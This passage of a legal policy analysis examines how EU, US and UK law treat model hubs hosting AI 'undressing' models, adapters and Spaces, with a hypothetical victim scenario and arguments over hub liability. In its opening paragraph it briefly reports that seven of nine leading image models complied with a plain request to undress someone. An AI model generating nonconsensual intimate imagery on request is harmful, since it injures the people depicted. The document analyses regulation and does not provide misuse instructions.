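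A Space is more clearly a system, since visitors can use it at once. The ban on undressing apps covers AI systems whether or not they are apps, which counters an argument Stan describes, that it will miss the tools on Hugging Face. Many owners of image-editing Spaces could have a problem, given that seven of nine leading models complied with a plain request to undress someone. Hugging Face would be a provider of any Space it built and released under its own name. Its position is less clear for Spaces that it runs but others developed. The regulation mentions providers who keep "effective control" through a platform, but this doesn't settle the question, because the phrase describes what providers should do, not who counts as one.

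The ban also covers only releases made "in the course of a commercial activity", so a hobbyist who gives away an adapter may fall outside it. The Act doesn't apply to people who use AI for purely personal purposes, though they may be committing a crime under national law if they create such images. Bouchaud and Semenzin, however, describe the ban as targeting users who create the images as well as companies.

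Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is whichever is lower, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), so a start-up with €1 million in turnover could be fined at most €70,000. If a regulator did hold Hugging Face responsible for a Space, 7% of its own revenue would be about $10 million, so the €35 million limit would apply. After the sale to Nvidia, a regulator might count Nvidia's turnover, which exceeds $200 billion a year. The maximum fine would then be over $14 billion, which is more than Nvidia is paying for Hugging Face.

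Enforcement has started with larger services. The European Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta, but no model hubs, how they keep undressing apps from spreading. On the first day of the EU's ban, nine of the ten most popular undressing sites were still online, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). Together, the ten sites had over 38 million visits in October, more than six million of them from the EU. These figures show how much of the activity takes place outside hubs, though one afternoon is too early to judge the ban.

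The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines for the ban until 8 January 2027. The final version could settle whether an adapter on its own counts as a system and who counts as the provider of a Space.

### Protection for hosts in the United States

American law protects hosts much more strongly. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, courts can't treat an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. In most cases this protects the service even after it learns that the material is harmful. A person who sued a hub for leaving up an adapter that imitates her would probably lose, though she could still sue the uploader. The main exceptions are federal criminal law and intellectual property law.

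Section 230 is less likely to protect a hub that helps to create harmful material. When a model running on a hub's machines turns a photograph into a nude, it creates a new picture, and it is unclear who "provided" it. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the section, have said that it shouldn't cover what generative AI produces. A court could still decide that the Space's owner and the visitor made the picture and that the hub only rented out a computer.

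Ranking models could also weaken a hub's protection under Section 230. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court ruled that TikTok's recommendations were the company's own speech, so Section 230 didn't protect it from a claim over a dangerous video it had recommended to a child. Other courts have disagreed. If more courts adopted the ruling, a hub might face more legal risk for listing an undressing model as trending than for hosting it. The ruling concerned recommendations that nobody had asked for, so it applies less clearly to a list that visitors sort themselves.

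Copyright has its own rules under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. A host avoids paying damages for its users' infringements if it removes material promptly after a valid notice and closes the accounts of repeat infringers. Hugging Face's formal process for copyright complaints matches these rules. The process helps a laboratory get a copy of its model removed only if copyright covers the weights.

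### Whether a model is a "depiction"

Since May 2026, the Take It Down Act of 2025 has required platforms to remove intimate images, including AI-made ones, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. Platforms must also make reasonable efforts to find identical copies, and the Federal Trade Commission can penalise those that don't comply. Civitai easily fits the Act's definition of a platform because users post pictures there. Hugging Face probably does too, though the Act's examples of user content include messages, videos and games but not models.

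The Act requires removal of an "intimate visual depiction", a phrase it defines using older laws whose definitions include data "capable of conversion into a visual image". That wording may not cover an adapter trained on one woman's photographs, even though software can turn the adapter into pictures of her. The wording was presumably meant for things like image files, which produce one particular picture, whereas an adapter produces whatever the user asks for and may never produce a nude.

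The Act's definition of an AI-made forgery supports the same conclusion. It requires that a reasonable person looking at the forgery be unable to tell it from a real picture, and an adapter can't be viewed as a picture. The Act is therefore better read as covering the sample pictures on a model's page but not the model. No court seems to have ruled on this.

### Senator Hassan's letter

Senator Hassan's letter of 30 July for the Joint Economic Committee (2026) bears on the unsettled part of US law. Besides requesting removal figures, she asked Hugging Face what review Spaces went through before becoming public. She also asked what roles the company, the Space's operator, the model's developer and any outside service provider each had in preventing misuse. Because the company had reportedly said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the site was technically impossible, she asked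 whether it had ever tried.

The letter creates no legal duty, and Hassan, who wrote it as the committee's senior minority member, can't force Hugging Face to answer. The company's account of who is responsible for what could still matter later. Claiming tight control over Spaces would make it harder for Hugging Face to present itself as a passive host, but lawmakers might decide the company needs new legal duties if it claimed little control.

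### Undressing tools in the United Kingdom

In England and Wales it is a crime to share an intimate image of an adult without consent, including a fake one. Since February 2026 it has also been a crime to create such a fake or ask someone else to. The Online Safety Act 2023 requires sites with user content to assess the risk of illegal material and to remove such material swiftly when they learn of it. The Act's definition of content includes "data of any description", so a model file can count as illegal material, but only if sharing that file is itself an offence.

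That is why a ban on the tools would matter to hubs. The government announced one in December 2025 and used its Crime and Policing Bill to bring it in. The same bill contained an offence for tools made or adapted to generate child abuse images, and defined those tools to include information in electronic form. An adapter would fit a definition like that more easily than it fits the EU's definition of an "AI system". A general image editor might not fit, because it wasn't made for that purpose.

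It is less clear when the ban on tools for undressing adults takes effect. The separate rules on removing images are further along. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) describes both the UK and the US as having newly enacted rules that require removal within 48 hours. EU law sets no fixed deadline for removal.

### One notice under three systems

Suppose a teacher called Marta Vale finds an adapter with her name in the title. Someone trained it on photographs from her Instagram account. Its page shows five AI-generated images of her, four ordinary and one nude. She asks the hub to take everything down.

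| | The nude picture | The adapter file |
|---|---|---|
| EU | The hub must act quickly once it has a clear notice | Probably the same, if the file itself breaks the law |
| US | The hub must remove it within 48 hours | No clear duty, except after a valid copyright notice |
| UK | The hub must remove it, within 48 hours under the new rules | Depends on the ban on undressing tools |

The picture is the easy part in all three places. Removing it would leave the adapter, which can make thousands more.

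In the EU, Vale could argue that the nude sample shows what the adapter is for. The uploader might reply that an adapter isn't an AI system and that giving it away isn't commercial. Vale would also have an argument under data protection law. In *Russmedia* (2025), the EU's highest court held that an online marketplace shared responsibility for a false sexual advertisement about a woman and couldn't rely on the protection for hosts. A hub page with a named woman's face and a nude body raises similar questions, although a hub isn't an advertising site. If the hub removed the file, it would have to tell the uploader why, and the uploader could appeal.

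In the US, Vale's best option may be copyright. She owns the copyright in any selfies the uploader used, though she would need a friend's help if the friend took the photographs. She could send the hub a takedown notice claiming that the adapter contains copies of the pictures. The claim is uncertain, because training doesn't always store recognisable copies. But a hub has little reason to defend a stranger's adapter, and the uploader would have to give a name and address to dispute the notice.

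If the page had only the four ordinary pictures, the US deadline would no longer apply, and in the EU and the UK Vale would have to show what the adapter was for without an obvious example. The hub could avoid this argument by banning models of private people made without their consent. Civitai has had such a rule since payment companies pressured it. The hub's policy may matter more to Vale than which country's law applies.

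### The case for more duties

A regulator can write to a handful of hubs much more easily than to thousands of pseudonymous uploaders. Hubs can also act with little effort, for example by checking uploads against a list of hashes or testing popular image editors. Hassan's letter cites an argument by the legal scholars Chau and He that companies controlling access to generative AI should take reasonable steps once they learn of harmful activity.

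Shultz and colleagues object that current EU rules take effect only after the harm is done and rely on victims to find and report it. They found 50 members of the European Parliament, 46 of them women, whom websites depicted in sexual deepfakes or associated with such material. They found live manipulated pictures in only eight cases. A politician may have staff to look for deepfakes, but someone like Vale may never learn that the adapter exists.

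Some proposals would give app stores, payment companies and hosts duties of their own, and have the EU's rules cover misuse of open-weight models. One option is "failure to prevent" liability, which Britain uses for corporate bribery. A company is liable when someone commits an offence on its behalf, unless it can show it had reasonable procedures to prevent the offence. For hubs, this would reward regular testing without requiring perfect results. However, an uploader doesn't act on a hub's behalf as an employee does for a company.

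### The case against

More liability would encourage hubs to remove too much. Suppose a hub gets 100 notices about obscure models, of which 10 are justified. Leaving up an illegal model costs the hub €20,000 on average, and a proper review costs €300. Ignoring all 100 notices would then cost an average of €200,000, and reviewing them would cost €30,000. Deleting all 100 models would cost almost nothing, because the 90 harmless ones bring in hardly any money. The DSA requires hubs to give reasons for removals and allow appeals, but this helps the owners of harmless models only if they care enough to object.

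Hubs would also gain more power over research. Someone building a detector for fake nudes needs models that generate them, and a hub's lawyers might not want to distinguish that project from an abusive one. A government that dislikes a model could quietly pressure one company instead of passing a law.

The third objection is that strict rules would drive uploads to less careful hosts. Some of Civitai's deleted models moved to Hugging Face, though most apparently didn't. Shultz and colleagues found that most of the harm is on small sites, often offshore, where duties on Hugging Face would have little effect. These facts limit what hub regulation can achieve, but they aren't good reasons to leave Vale's adapter on the largest hub.

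These objections are strongest against a general duty to keep dangerous models off a site, because nobody can predict every use of a model from its weights. They are much weaker against a deadline for removing adapters that reproduce the likeness of a named person who objects, or against a duty to regularly test popular Spaces, which run on the hub's own machines. A hub can meet either requirement without deciding in general what the public may download.
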